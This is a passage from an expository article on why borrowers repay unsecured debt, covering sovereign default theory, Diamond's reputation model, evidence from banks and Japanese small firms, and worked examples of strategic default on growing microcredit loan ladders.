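# Borrower reputation, growing loans and strategic default

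## Why a borrower repays when nobody can force it

A borrower's reputation is what lenders believe, based on its past payments, about whether it is the kind of borrower that repays. Reputation matters most in unsecured credit, where the lender has no claim on a particular asset, such as a house or car, if the borrower doesn't repay. Credit card debt and nearly all lending to governments are unsecured. Lenders in these markets often start a new borrower on a small loan and lend more after each repayment, a practice called progressive lending. Much of the theory of why borrowers repay unsecured debt grew out of lending to governments, because courts have the least power to make governments pay.

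When a company goes bankrupt, a legal procedure lets its creditors recover whatever its assets allow, but a country's creditors have no such procedure. Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, examined the legal routes to repayment and found nearly all of them blocked. The borrowing country's courts may refuse to hear a suit. Courts in the lender's country often refuse too, under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, which shields one state from the courts of another. A creditor who wins a judgment must still find assets to seize.

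Governments still repay a good deal of their debt. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, pointed out that many of the largest debtors made significant repayments even during the debt crisis of the 1980s. Leaving aside moral obligation, they gave three reasons a country might repay: lenders may be able to seize collateral, a country that repays may find it easier to borrow again, and lenders may be able to impose sanctions that disrupt its trade and finance.

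Collateral does little to explain why governments repay, because the assets that creditors could seize abroad are worth only a small fraction of the debt. That leaves sanctions and the prospect of future credit, and Bulow and Rogoff put more weight on sanctions. A country that repudiates its loans has to ship its goods by roundabout routes to avoid seizure, and it loses the short-term credit that most trade depends on. Peruvian officials put the cost of getting round such sanctions at 10 to 15% of the value of their country's trade. Bulow and Rogoff doubted that the prospect of future credit was a strong reason to repay, partly because historical studies by Eichengreen and by Lindert and Morton had found that past repayment records had little bearing on a country's ability to borrow.

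### Defaults that borrowers choose and defaults that they do not

All three reasons assume that borrowers have a choice. Often they don't, as when a worker loses her job and has no money to repay the loan, which is called inability default. In a strategic default, the borrower could repay but doesn't, because keeping the money is worth more to them than repaying. The lender suffers the same loss either way. Threatening to withhold future loans may persuade a strategic defaulter to repay, but it can't work on a borrower who doesn't have the money.

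Strategic default is hard to tell apart from inability to pay, because lenders rarely see what the borrower could have paid. One of the better measurements comes from American mortgages. A homeowner who owes more than the house is worth (negative equity) has a motive to walk away even with money in the bank. Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, compared defaulters in that position with borrowers who had no strategic motive, and concluded that negative equity alone explained only 6% of the defaults. Bad events in the household's life alone explained 70%, and the remaining 24% required both a bad event and negative equity. The strategic share was about a tenth of what earlier work had suggested.

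Mortgages are secured loans, though, and a family that stops paying can lose its home, so the 6% does not carry over to unsecured credit. Conscience may also hold people back. In a survey by Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, reported by the trade publication HousingWire, respondents who thought default immoral were 77% less likely to say they would walk away from a mortgage they could afford. No household said it would do so when the shortfall was under 10% of the house's value, but 17% said they would at a shortfall of 50%. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that people are more willing to default when they have more to gain from it.

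Government defaults are closer to the strategic end. Bulow and Rogoff went so far as to write that ability to pay is never truly the issue, since none of the major Latin American debtors except Chile owed as much as one year's national product. Eaton and Gersovitz, more cautiously, called the voluntary element in non-repayment hard to define, but held that a government that could still raise the foreign exchange has decided to spend it at home. They cited thirteen countries in default in the 1930s, with combined debts of more than $1.8 billion, that bought back about a quarter of their own bonds at prices the defaults had depressed. The money spent on those purchases could have paid at least some of the interest they owed.

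### The repayment condition

For a borrower that is able to pay, the decision comes down to a comparison. If it pays, it keeps its continuation value, which is what future access to credit is worth to it today. If it defaults, it keeps the money it owed and gets its outside option, meaning whatever it can obtain afterwards without the lenders it has lost. So it repays when

amount due + outside option ≤ continuation value.

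Suppose the interest rate is 10%, the continuation value is 220 and the outside option is 0. The borrower repays if it owes no more than 220, so the largest loan it will repay is 220 ÷ 1.1 = 200. (At exactly 220 it is indifferent, and the convention is that it repays.) On a loan of 210 it would owe 231 and gain 11 by defaulting. The example holds the continuation value fixed for simplicity. In practice, it depends on how much lenders will offer later, which depends on what they believe about the borrower.

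Eaton, Gersovitz and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Pure Theory of Country Risk*, derived the same rule from a two-period model, with a single penalty for default in place of the gap between continuation value and outside option. Lenders who know the penalty never lend past the limit, so no borrower defaults or suffers the penalty. A borrower that wants more than the limit cannot get it at the going rate, and would gain from a harsher penalty because lenders could then trust it with more. If there were no penalty, lenders would not lend at all, so there would still be no defaults. They called the approach "a theory of rationing, not one of lender losses".

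A lender cannot always cover a higher risk of default by charging more interest, because interest adds to the amount due. Suppose a borrower will repay no more than 220. At 20% interest, that borrower will repay a loan of at most 183. At 10%, the borrower owes 209 on a loan of 190 and is willing to pay it. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that the borrower will be unable to pay, through no fault of their own, a lender who wants to break even must ask for 209 ÷ 0.9, or about 232. The borrower will not pay that much, so the premium meant to cover inability to pay leads to strategic default. In a related argument, Eaton and Gersovitz pointed out that charging a higher rate on new loans to a country that has already defaulted is no punishment, since a borrower that does not mean to pay is indifferent to the rate.

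Bulow and Rogoff objected that even this limit may be too high. A debtor about to default can bargain, and its creditors would rather take part of what it owes than carry out a threat that gains them little. In their model the debtor knows this from the start, so the amount it can safely borrow depends on how much lenders could extract in a negotiation, which may be well below the full cost of default.

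### Where the value of future credit comes from

The 220 in the example was assumed without justification. In 1981 Eaton and Gersovitz gave the first formal account of what might determine such a number for a government, and their Princeton study of that year explains the model in prose. They left courts and armies aside and asked what a country loses if lenders never deal with it again.

A country that borrows only once loses nothing by defaulting, so it will repudiate its debt as soon as it would have to pay lenders more than it receives from them. Rational lenders foresee this and don't lend to it. The typical country's income fluctuates. It borrows when its income is low and repays when its income is high, because it will need to borrow again. In the simplest version of the model, income alternates forever between a low and a high value, and a country that misses a payment can never borrow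 again. The gain from defaulting grows with the debt, but the loss, which is having no access to loans in future low-income years, does not depend on what the country owes today. Lenders can therefore work out the credit limit, which is the debt at which the gain equals the loss.

An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. A country's income alternates between 80 in lean years and 120 in good ones. Its satisfaction each year is the logarithm of its consumption, so an extra unit matters more when consumption is low, and it values next year's satisfaction at 0.8 of this year's. It cannot save, and interest is 10%. If it could bind itself to repay, it would borrow about 25 in each lean year. But when 27.5 came due in the good year, repaying would reduce its satisfaction by ln 120 − ln 92.5 = 0.26, while access to the next lean-year loan would add only 0.8 × (ln 105 − ln 80) = 0.22,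 so it would default. The same comparison recurs every two years, so looking further ahead does not change the result. The largest loan the country would choose to repay is about 8, and informed lenders will lend no more than that.

If income instead swings between 60 and 140, the average is the same but the lean years are worse, and the country would like to borrow about 44. It loses 0.42 by repaying with interest in the good year, less than the 0.44 the next loan is worth to it, so it repays and lenders can lend it the full amount. The country with the less stable income is the safer borrower because it has a greater need for future loans.

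This holds cleanly only if everyone can foresee the ups and downs in income. When income is uncertain, a debt may fall due during a run of bad years, when repaying hurts most. More variable income then makes such runs more likely, even though it also makes exclusion more harmful. Eaton and Gersovitz saw three ways for lenders to respond: lend so little that the country will repay in any year, charge a premium and accept some defaults, or refinance the debt until income recovers. Refinancing works only if lenders can tell bad luck from bad management.

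They also tested the theory on data for 45 developing countries in 1970 and 1974. The estimated credit limit rose with the variability of export earnings, as the model implies, and in 56 of the 81 observations the country appeared more likely than not to be held at its limit. Any such estimate calls for caution, because nobody observes a credit limit directly and the method has to infer from a country's characteristics whether it borrowed all it wanted or all it could get. Faster growth, which in theory could weaken the motive to repay by making future loans less necessary, had no clear effect.

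The model depends heavily on exclusion, meaning that lenders refuse to lend to a borrower who has defaulted. It needs a future with no known end. If both sides knew which loan would be the last, the borrower would not repay it, so lenders would not make it. The loan before it would then become the last, and the same reasoning would rule out every earlier loan. The model also needs every lender to refuse a defaulter. Eaton and colleagues argued that this is believable where lenders compete so closely that they earn no profit on any one loan, because refusing a defaulter then costs them nothing. Economists dispute whether exclusion can support any debt at all. Bulow and Rogoff challenged the reputation argument, and Cole and Kehoe defend a version of it against their challenge.

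### What the lender does not know

In the version of the model without uncertainty, lenders know the borrower's income, needs and patience and can compute the limit, so they would learn nothing new from a record of past repayments. Real lenders look at records because they know much less, and Eaton and colleagues distinguished two kinds of problems that result.

Adverse selection arises when a lender cannot tell bad risks from good ones. If it offers everyone the same terms, it may attract mainly borrowers who know they are unlikely to repay. Moral hazard is the borrower's temptation to act against the lender's interests once it has the money. A firm may put the loan into a risky project because it keeps the gains if the project succeeds, while the lender bears much of the loss if it fails. A borrower may also quietly take further loans elsewhere until it owes more than it is willing to repay.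 Eaton and colleagues thought both problems less pressing for governments than the lack of enforcement, since outsiders often know a country's economy as well as its own politicians do. When the borrower is a household or a small firm with no accounts to show, telling good risks from bad may be the larger problem.

The word "reputation" covers two different ideas here. In one family of models, some borrowers are good risks and others are bad, and lenders use past behaviour to judge which is which. A bad risk may pay on time for fear of being found out. In the other family, which includes the 1981 model, all borrowers are alike and everyone knows what they are like. They repay because a default would end their access to credit, so the "reputation" they protect is the value of that access. It is clearer to use "reputation" only for the lenders' belief and to call the value of future credit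 "continuation value", because a long record can improve the belief without changing the continuation value.

The borrower whose continuation value is 220 has repaid 20, then 50, then 110, each on time. A lender who has only this record cannot distinguish this borrower from one that would repay any sum. The difference will show only when a debt of more than 220 falls due. That may happen soon on a loan ladder, a schedule of loans in which each repayment opens a larger one. What can a lender learn from small repaid debts about whether the borrower will repay a large one? People now ask the same question about the safety promises of AI developers, which may become more expensive to keep as the companies' revenue grows.

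## How a clean record can make a borrower safer

When a borrower repays a loan, lenders have a little more reason to think it a good risk, so they offer it better terms next time, and the borrower then has those terms to lose. In *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets*, Diamond (1989) worked out how these two effects build on each other when every loan is the same size. The borrowers are firms, and their lenders face the risk that a firm will gamble with the money. Diamond found that a clean record can make a firm more careful. But a firm may gamble until it has a record, and it gambles again near the end if it knows when its last loan will come.

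### Three kinds of firm

In the model, a firm has no money of its own and needs one unit each period to carry out a project. Some firms are good risks, which have only a safe project that always returns an amount G. They need not be more honest than other firms. Bad risks have only a risky project, which returns a larger amount B with probability π and otherwise nothing. The remaining firms can choose between the two projects every period. Lenders know how many firms of each kind there are but can't tell them apart. They don't see which project a firm picks or how much it earns, only whether it has ever defaulted.

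Suppose lenders can earn 1.1 on each unit of money without taking any risk. The safe project returns 1.4. The risky project returns 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 1, so no lender would knowingly finance it. Of every 100 firms, 40 are bad risks and nearly all the rest are good risks. Only a handful can choose between the two projects, too few to affect the interest rate.

A firm with a choice may still prefer the risky project, because the lender loses its money if the project fails. If a firm will borrow only once and will owe 1.1, the safe project leaves it with 0.3. The risky project leaves it with 0.9 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 0.45 on average. A smaller debt makes the risky project less attractive relative to the safe one, because the firm always repays with the safe project but only half the time with the risky one. At a debt of 0.8 the two projects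 would be worth the same to the firm, but no lender would lend 1 to get back 0.8.

A firm that defaults never gets another loan, and lenders don't have to agree on this or promise it in advance. A good risk always has the money to pay, so a default reveals that the firm is either a bad risk or one that can choose between safe and risky projects. No lender would knowingly finance either type. A firm with a choice would gamble with its final loan, so nobody would make that loan. The loan before it would then be the final one, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier loan. Each lender in the model is in the market for a single period, so it has no old losses to recover and no interest in punishing anyone, and it refuses a defaulter because the loan would lose money. Eaton and Gersovitz assumed that defaulters lose access to credit, whereas in this model lenders refuse them out of self-interest.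 In a variant where even the risky project is worth financing, a defaulter pays a higher rate instead of losing credit altogether, and the effect on its incentives is similar.

### How the interest rate falls

Competition keeps lenders' average return at 1.1, so the amount a firm owes depends on how many firms will pay. In the first period, lenders make 100 loans and need 110 back. The 60 good risks will pay, and so will the 20 bad risks, out of 40, whose projects succeed. With 80 firms paying, each must owe 110 ÷ 80 = 1.375.

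The 20 firms that defaulted now drop out. Of the 80 that remain, only 20 are bad risks, and 10 of those will fail in the second period. Lenders need 88 from the 70 firms that will pay, so the amount each firm owes falls to 88 ÷ 70, or 1.257. In the third period it is 77 ÷ 65, or 1.185, and in the fourth 71.5 ÷ 62.5, or 1.144. It keeps falling towards 1.1 as the last bad risks drop out.

In general, if r is the riskless return and b is the share of bad risks at the start, the amount due in period t is

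r(t) = r × [bπ^(t−1) + 1 − b] ÷ [bπ^t + 1 − b].

The top of the fraction is the share of the original firms still borrowing, and the bottom is the share that will repay this time.

The rate has fallen because a clean record has become better evidence that a firm is a good risk, not because any firm has changed its behaviour. The good risks were safe from the start, and a surviving bad risk is as likely to fail in the fourth period as in the first. Only the firms with a choice can improve their conduct.

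### When a firm chooses the safe project

A firm with a choice has to compare what each project leaves it with, including its future. Write V(t+1) for its continuation value at the start of the next period. If it takes the safe project, it ends the period with G − r(t) + V(t+1). If it takes the risky one, it gets B − r(t) + V(t+1) with probability π, and otherwise nothing, since a failure ends its access to credit. Setting the two side by side and rearranging gives the rule: the firm chooses the safe project as long as

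r(t) − V(t+1) ≤ (G − πB) ÷ (1 − π).

In the example the right-hand side is (1.4 − 1) ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, which is also the value at which a firm borrowing only once would be indifferent. The value of a firm's future has the same effect as a reduction in its debt, so a firm that owes 1.1 but has a future worth 0.5 is as careful as a firm that owes 0.6 and has no future.

One finds the continuation values by working backwards from the last period. The table shows them for a market that lasts 30 periods, where firms value money received one period later at 0.7 of what it would be worth now. The differences are calculated from the unrounded figures.

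| Period | Amount due, r(t) | Continuation value, V(t+1) | Difference | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.375 | 0.525 | 0.850 | risky |
| 2 | 1.257 | 0.607 | 0.650 | safe |
| 3 | 1.185 | 0.652 | 0.532 | safe |
| 4 | 1.144 | 0.676 | 0.468 | safe |
| 15 | 1.100 | 0.697 | 0.403 | safe |
| 29 | 1.100 | 0.315 | 0.785 | safe |
| 30 | 1.100 | 0 | 1.100 | risky |

In the first period, the safe project would leave the firm with 0.025 after paying its debt, plus a future worth 0.525, for a total of 0.550. The risky project offers an even chance of 0.625 plus the same future, for an expected total of 0.575, so the firm chooses the risky project. Half the firms that do so fail and never borrow again. The other half keep a clean record by luck, and from the second period until the one before the last they behave exactly as the good risks do. They have the same projects to choose from as before,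 but they now choose the safe one because they pay less interest and have a more valuable future to protect.

### Why new borrowers are the hardest to discipline

Adverse selection makes moral hazard worse. Lenders charge an unknown firm a high rate because so many unknown firms are bad risks, and the high rate weakens the firm's motive to be careful. Interest takes almost everything the safe project earns this period, and because the rate falls only gradually, the next few periods are worth less too.

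If bad risks make up 20% of firms instead of 40%, the first amount due is 1.222 and the continuation value is 0.629. The difference is 0.593, well under 0.8, so a firm with a choice takes the safe project from the first period. If bad risks exceed about 43% of firms, the market closes, because the first amount due rises above 1.4, which even a good risk can't pay. In this example, new firms borrow and gamble only in the narrow range where bad risks make up between about 37% and 43% of firms. Diamond was explicit that the slow start arises only under certain conditions. If the safe project is profitable enough, borrowers are careful from the beginning in any market that opens. If firms value future profits too little, the record never has any effect. In the example, firms that value money a period later at half its present worth or less gamble every time.

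A new borrower is also more likely to gamble if the safe project yields less, the risky one pays more when it succeeds, or the riskless return is higher. The effect of the bad risks' chance of success is less clear. If they fail more often, the first interest rate is higher, but it also falls faster because they drop out sooner.

The example assumes that firms with a choice are too rare for their decisions to affect the rate. When there are many of them, the rate depends on what lenders expect them to do. Diamond showed that firms offer the lowest rate lenders will accept, so they get the low rate whenever it would lead those with a choice to choose the safe option. Otherwise, lenders charge every firm a higher rate to cover the extra gambling. The extra gambling can even make lenders stop lending. With 40% bad risks, as in the table, they would refuse to make the first loan if more than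 about 3% of all firms had a choice.

Earlier theories of reputation mostly predicted the opposite, with good behavior coming first. In Holmström's model of managers' careers, people try hardest at the start, when observers know least and each new result changes their opinion most. In the model of Kreps and Wilson, everyone can see what a player does. A firm seen taking the risky project could never again be taken for a good risk, so it would have to behave well from the first period or not at all. In Diamond's model the choice of project is hidden, and a firm whose risky project succeeds looks exactly like a careful one, so a firm can start badly and reform later. Diamond expected the same pattern in other markets where buyers can't see quality and many sellers are bad, because new sellers get low prices, have little to lose and supply poor goods.

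The model also implies that lenders have a reason to watch new borrowers more closely. In *Monitoring and Reputation*, a follow-up on how firms choose between banks and the bond market, Diamond (1991) found that borrowers with middling credit ratings rely on bank loans, which come with monitoring.

### Tests on banks and small firms

The model predicts that borrowers that survive will pay less to borrow as their record gets longer, and that some of them will also start taking less risk. The evidence for the first prediction is much better.

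One test uses the paper money that private banks issued in the United States before the Civil War. Each note was a debt that the bank promised to pay in coin to whoever brought it in. Traders discounted notes more heavily when they trusted the bank less. Gorton (1993), in *Reputation Formation in Early Bank Debt Markets*, studied banks that first issued notes between 1838 and 1860, when many states let almost anyone open a bank. The market discounted their notes more heavily than those of banks with a credit history, but the extra discount shrank for the banks that survived. The extra discount also gave holders a reason to redeem new banks' notes for coin, which tested those banks early. Lenders learned about banks more precisely as the railway and the telegraph spread.

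Note prices are only a rough measure of trust, though. Weber's *Were U.S. State Banknotes Priced as Securities?* (2005) found that notes sold for more when the issuing bank was paying out coin, and that prices generally reflected the cost of redeeming the notes. But the link was loose, and some notes from distant banks traded at full value. A few decades earlier, repeated dealings with a single Massachusetts bank seem to have built trust in borrowers, as survival did for the new banks. Wang's *Paying Back to Borrow More* examined every loan the Plymouth Bank made between 1803 and 1832 and concluded that borrowers with little collateral established their creditworthiness by borrowing repeatedly.

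The largest test covers more than 200,000 small Japanese firms, which Sakai, Uesugi and Watanabe (2005) followed from 1997 to 2002 in *Firm Age and the Evolution of Borrowing Costs*. They measured borrowing costs as each firm's interest payments divided by its debt, removed the effect of changes in general interest rates, and compared firms of different ages. Borrowing costs fell by about 1.7 percentage points between a firm's founding and its fiftieth year, most of it in the early years. This is a large fall, since the average firm paid 2.83%. About 36% of it came from the exit of defaulting firms, which had been paying more than the others, and the remainder came from lower costs for the firms that survived. In real estate, however, costs tended to rise with age.

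The 64% doesn't show that surviving firms became safer. In the worked example, the survivors' amount due fell from 1.375 to 1.257 after one period only because lenders had learned more about who was left. The good and bad risks behaved exactly as before, yet the whole fall would count towards the 64%.

In their 2005 version, Sakai and colleagues tested whether firms had changed by looking at how much their profits fluctuated. After controlling for firm size, they found no link between a firm's age and the volatility of its profits. They concluded that banks had been learning about their customers and that Diamond's mechanism was not at work. In a 2008 revision, they favoured Diamond's explanation instead. Surviving firms became more profitable as they aged, even before deducting interest, which the researchers took as a sign that the firms themselves had changed. They also favoured Diamond's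 explanation in the published version of 2010, which used a sample of about 100,000 firms.

The earlier test seems more relevant because the model is about risk, and the volatility of profits is at least a rough measure of risk, whereas a firm may become more profitable with age simply because its managers learn the business. Sakai and colleagues called the evidence from profits indirect and noted that the rival explanations could all be true at once. These studies leave little doubt that lenders reward a record, but it is still unclear whether the reward makes firms take less risk.

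### The last loan

In the final period the firm has no future credit to protect, so the difference between the amount due and the continuation value jumps to 1.1. A firm with a choice gambles again. By then it has made 29 clean repayments and pays the lowest rate in the market. Lenders who judged it by the length of its record would trust it most in this period, although it has the least reason to be careful.

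In this model lending continues to the last period, whereas in Eaton and Gersovitz's model a known end ruled out all lending. Lenders make even the last loan because nearly all the firms left are good risks that will pay. The prospect of that loan gives the firm something to protect the period before. In period 29 its future consists of one gamble worth 0.315, which is just enough to keep it careful. If firms were less patient and valued money a period later at 0.6 of its present worth, they would gamble in the last two periods. Diamond proved that, when a record has any effect, this final stretch of gambling is limited in length however long the market lasts. Where many firms have a choice, they can't all start gambling at once, because lenders would then raise the rate, perhaps beyond what the safe project can pay. So for some periods, some of these firms gamble while the others choose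 the safe project.

Few real firms know the date of their last loan. The closest case may be a small business whose owner is near retirement and has no successor. Tsuruta (2026), in *Credit Allocation for SMEs in an Aging Economy*, examined more than 950,000 small Japanese firms between 2005 and 2024. Among firms whose managers were 70 or older, those without a successor were 0.08 percentage points more likely to default in the following year than those with one. This difference is small compared with the default rates of 2 to 4% a year in Sakai and colleagues' data. Defaults among older managers without successors stood out in the years after the 2008 financial crisis and again after the pandemic.

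This fits the idea that a firm with a short future has less reason to look after its credit, but it isn't evidence of gambling. The firms without successors grew their assets more slowly, which looks more like running a business down than betting it on a risky project. A struggling business may also find it harder to attract a successor. The behaviour of lenders is perhaps more telling, because a bank knows its customer's age and the loan officers whose reports Tsuruta used also ask about succession. Yet firms with older managers and no successor relied more on bank loans, and the lack of a successor added only about 0.02 percentage points to their interest costs. Their reliance on banks increased during the crises, which Tsuruta linked to public guarantees that protected banks from losses.

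### When easier credit weakens discipline

Reputation can also fail when borrowing has no end in sight. Asano (2016), in *Reputation acquisition in imperfect financial markets*, added market imperfections to Diamond's model and found that discipline collapses when pledgeability rises and interest rates decline over time. Pledgeability is the share of a project's returns that a borrower can credibly promise to outside investors, and it tends to rise as laws and financial markets develop. The financial crisis that began in 2007 prompted the study. In a summary for the Japanese grant database KAKEN, Asano wrote that before the crisis, people commonly believed firms would avoid excessive risk because they needed a good reputation to keep raising money. He blamed the belief's failure on the development of financial markets and on low interest rates around the world.

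The effect of interest rates is surprising because it is the opposite of the one in Diamond's original model, where lower rates leave a firm with more profit from the safe project and a more valuable future to protect. One possible explanation is that a good record gives a borrower less of an advantage when almost anyone can raise money cheaply. The result is theoretical and doesn't measure how much either change contributed to the crisis, but it shows that Diamond's conclusion about cheap credit depends on how the rest of the financial market works.

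Asano's other model, also described in the KAKEN summary, was meant to explain why managers take more risk in countries that protect investors well. In this model, managers take that risk because they want to be known for high returns. This can't happen in Diamond's model, where lenders see only whether a firm has defaulted, so a very high return does no more for its reputation than repaying the loan. Whether a reputation makes a borrower careful therefore depends partly on what the record includes.

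### What keeps the firms paying

There is no strategic default in Diamond's model. The loan contract lets the lender liquidate a firm that doesn't pay, and liquidation destroys whatever the project has produced, so a firm that held back the money would end up with nothing. Firms default only when they can't repay, although a firm with a choice of projects may have caused this by gambling. The misconduct a record discourages is this gamble, which happens before the debt falls due.

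Firms in the example repay largely because of the threat of liquidation. A firm's future is never worth more than 0.7, and the amount due never falls below 1.1. If firms could simply keep the money, none would satisfy the repayment condition, and all would default on the first loan. The prospect of future credit is enough to make a firm careful with its project but far too small to make it hand over the money. This matters most for lending to governments, because creditors can seize so little from them.

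The loans also stay the same size, at one unit in every period. As a firm's record lengthens, its interest rate falls and it owes less each time, while its future becomes more valuable until the end approaches. Both changes favour the safe project. On a loan ladder, the amount due rises after every repayment. This works against the growing value of the record, and Diamond's result does not show which effect is stronger.

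## Why borrowers repay small loans and default on large ones

Progressive lending is a standard feature of the classic microcredit contract, according to the development research digest VoxDev (2024). In *A theory of progressive lending*, Dasgupta and Mookherjee (2023) noted that every microfinance lender in India, Bangladesh and Vietnam on a 2017 industry list lent this way. Most microfinance lenders also never lend to defaulters again, according to *Dynamic Incentives in Credit Markets* (2018), a study of a digital lender in Africa.

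The prospect of a larger loan gives borrowers a reason to repay a small one. Once they receive the larger loan, they have more to gain by keeping the money instead of repaying it.

### Four repayments and a default

For example, a trader borrows at 10% interest to buy stock, which she sells for 20% more than it cost. On a loan of 100, she takes in 120, owes 110 and keeps 10. If she defaults, she keeps all 120 but can never borrow again, and she earns 0 without a loan (her outside option). She values money that arrives one loan later at 0.9 of the same amount now, so her discount factor is 0.9. Her first loan is 100. Each repayment raises the next loan by 5% up to the fifth loan, and later loans stay at that size.

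In these models, the trader is an opportunistic borrower, who repays only as long as repaying leaves her better off than defaulting, unlike a committed borrower, who always repays. The table shows what she owes on each loan and what her future credit is worth to her when the debt falls due. The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Loan | Size | Amount due | Continuation value | Difference | Decision |
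|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 110.0 | 122.5 | 12.5 | repays |
| 2 | 105.0 | 115.5 | 125.6 | 10.1 | repays |
| 3 | 110.3 | 121.3 | 128.6 | 7.3 | repays |
| 4 | 115.8 | 127.3 | 131.3 | 3.9 | repays |
| 5 | 121.6 | 133.7 | 131.3 | −2.4 | defaults |

The calculation starts at the fifth loan, on which she owes 133.7, and works backwards. If she repays, the next loan will be the same size, and the most she can get from it is 145.9, by selling the stock and defaulting. That is worth 131.3 to her now, so she does better to default at once and keep the 133.7. Repaying forever would be worse still, because a gain of 12.2 per loan is worth only 109.4 today.

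When the fourth loan falls due, the borrower owes 127.3, and the chance to default on the fifth is worth 131.3, so she repays. The same comparison favors repaying each of the first three loans by a wider margin. She repays all four so that she can default later on a larger loan.

This only works if the loans grow fast enough. Repaying a loan of size L in order to default on the next one, which is larger by a fraction g, is worthwhile if

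0.9 × 1.2 × (1 + g) × L ≥ 1.1 × L,

which means that g must be at least about 1.85%. If loans grew by 1% a rung, she would default on the first. The same woman would look like a terrible risk to a cautious lender and an excellent one to a more generous lender, at least for four loans. Nor would a longer record help. On a ladder of twenty rungs she would make nineteen repayments and then default on a loan of 253.

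If the loans grew by 5% forever, she would never default, but the hundredth loan would be more than 12,500. Martinelli (1995), in *Small Firms, Borrowing Constraints, and Reputation*, made the same point about firms tempted to gamble with borrowed money. If steady credit isn't valuable enough to keep them careful, only an endless series of growing loans could, "as in a bubble", but a firm can only use so much money.

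Small changes would make the trader safe to lend to. With a discount factor of 0.92, she would repay every time, because the future gains from steady loans would be worth 115% of each loan to her and she owes only 110%. Cutting the interest rate from 10% to 8% would also be just enough, because on a loan of 100 she would owe 108, and the future gains of 12 a loan would also be worth 108.

### How the lender fares

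Suppose that a lender has 100 borrowers, of whom 60 are committed and 40 are opportunistic, like the trader. The lender pays nothing for its funds and doesn't discount later gains. In the first four rounds everyone repays, and the lender earns 4,310 in interest. In the fifth round the committed borrowers pay 729 in interest, but the opportunistic ones keep the 4,862 they borrowed. Over the five rounds the lender gains 177.

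It would have lost money with slightly fewer committed borrowers. Each committed borrower brings in 55.3 over five loans, while each opportunistic one pays 43.1 in interest and then costs the lender 121.6, a net loss of 78.4. If p is the committed share, the lender breaks even when

55.3 × p = 78.4 × (1 − p),

so p has to be about 59%. The calculation stops after the fifth loan. If the committed borrowers went on to take five more loans of the same size, the break-even share would fall to about 40%. If the lender's money cost it 5% a loan, the share over five loans would be nearly 80%.

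Taken alone, the fifth round has an expected loss of 4,133. A lender that stopped after the fourth would keep all its interest, but if borrowers expected it to stop there, the opportunistic ones would default on the fourth loan instead. To get four rounds without defaults, the lender must either credibly promise the fifth loan or expect enough later business to make that loan worthwhile. About six further rounds with the 60 committed borrowers would earn back the loss.

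If the lender knew that every borrower was opportunistic, it would make no loans at all. It would refuse to make the fifth loan, so the fourth would be the last. Borrowers would then default on the fourth, so the lender would refuse that one too, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier loan, as in Eaton and Gersovitz's model. Opportunistic borrowers can borrow here only because the lender might be dealing with someone committed, and the interest that committed borrowers pay covers much of the loss from defaults.

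### What a lender learns from four repayments

Before the first loan, the lender thinks that any given borrower has a 60% chance of being committed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the belief after four repayments:

chance of being committed = 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × q),

where q is the chance that an opportunistic borrower has a clean record at this point. A committed borrower is certain to have one, but so is the trader. With q equal to 1, the answer is 0.6. After 400 repayments and no defaults, the lender knows no more about any of its borrowers than it did at the start. Economists call this pooling: different types behave alike, so their behaviour doesn't tell them apart.

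The answer would be different if opportunistic borrowers had defaulted on each loan with a probability of 20%. Only 41% of them would have repaid all four loans (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The belief would rise to 65% after one repayment, then 70%, 75% and 79%. The record of four repaid loans is the same in both cases, but its value as evidence depends on how likely an opportunistic borrower was to default on one of them.

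If the remaining opportunistic borrowers were about to default, even 79% confidence would be too low to justify the next loan on its own expected return. A lender that gains 10 when a loan of 100 is repaid and loses 100 when it isn't needs to be 91% sure of repayment. At a 20% failure rate, reaching that level would take nine repayments without a failure.

In Diamond's model, a borrower's repayment record distinguished good risks from bad ones because bad risks could not control whether their projects failed. But an opportunistic borrower chooses when to default, and has a strong incentive to wait until the lender has a lot of money at stake.

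Starting with a tiny loan doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the lender offers a test loan of 10, then a loan of 100 to anyone who repays it. The trader owes 11 on the test loan, and the chance to default on the 100 is worth 108 to her, so she repays the test loan. She would default on it only if she expected no larger loan to follow.

This is a general problem of trust. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to rely on another person whose motives are unknown. Only actions can show that the other person is reliable. People therefore benefit from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information or doing useful services, which can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract. But an enemy can also gain by behaving like a friend for a while, and Sobel described when it is worth exploiting the reputation.

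An opportunistic borrower on the loan ladder defaults when the debt exceeds what the borrower can still gain from later loans. The earlier repayments still benefit the lender, which collects 43.1 in interest from each opportunistic borrower over the first four loans. But the lender can't treat those repayments as evidence about whether the borrower will repay the fifth.

### How large the top loan can be

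A series of growing loans is safe for the lender if the borrower would keep repaying once the loans reach their maximum size. The trader would not, whatever the maximum, because her gain and her debt grow in proportion. For many small businesses, repayment stops being worthwhile above a certain loan size because they run out of good uses for the money.

Suppose a shopkeeper can profitably use only 100. He makes 20 on it after interest, and any further borrowing earns just enough to cover its own interest. With the trader's discount factor of 0.9, steady credit is worth 180 to him, so he will repay a debt of up to 180, which is what he would owe on a loan of about 164 at 10% interest. If his loans rise to 150 and stay there, he never defaults, but if they rise to 200, he defaults on the loan of 200.

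*How far can we go?*, a study of loan sizes in microcredit, similarly concluded that growing loans are safe over a range, beyond which a rational borrower defaults strategically. The range depends partly on the borrower's productivity, the interest rate and how much the household needs to live on. Crowdfunding sites often rate borrowers on social data, and the study argued that they also need to know what a borrower's business can produce with more money. A record of repaying smaller loans gives little information about this.

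### Why start below the top?

In several models, even a lender who can work out the largest safe loan has reason not to offer it from the beginning, because the amount a borrower can safely owe is small at first and grows as the relationship continues.

Martinelli took Diamond's setting and let the size of the loan vary. The extra profit from gambling depends on the size of the current loan, but part of what the firm stands to lose is its profit on later loans. A small first loan therefore makes gambling less attractive without reducing that later profit.

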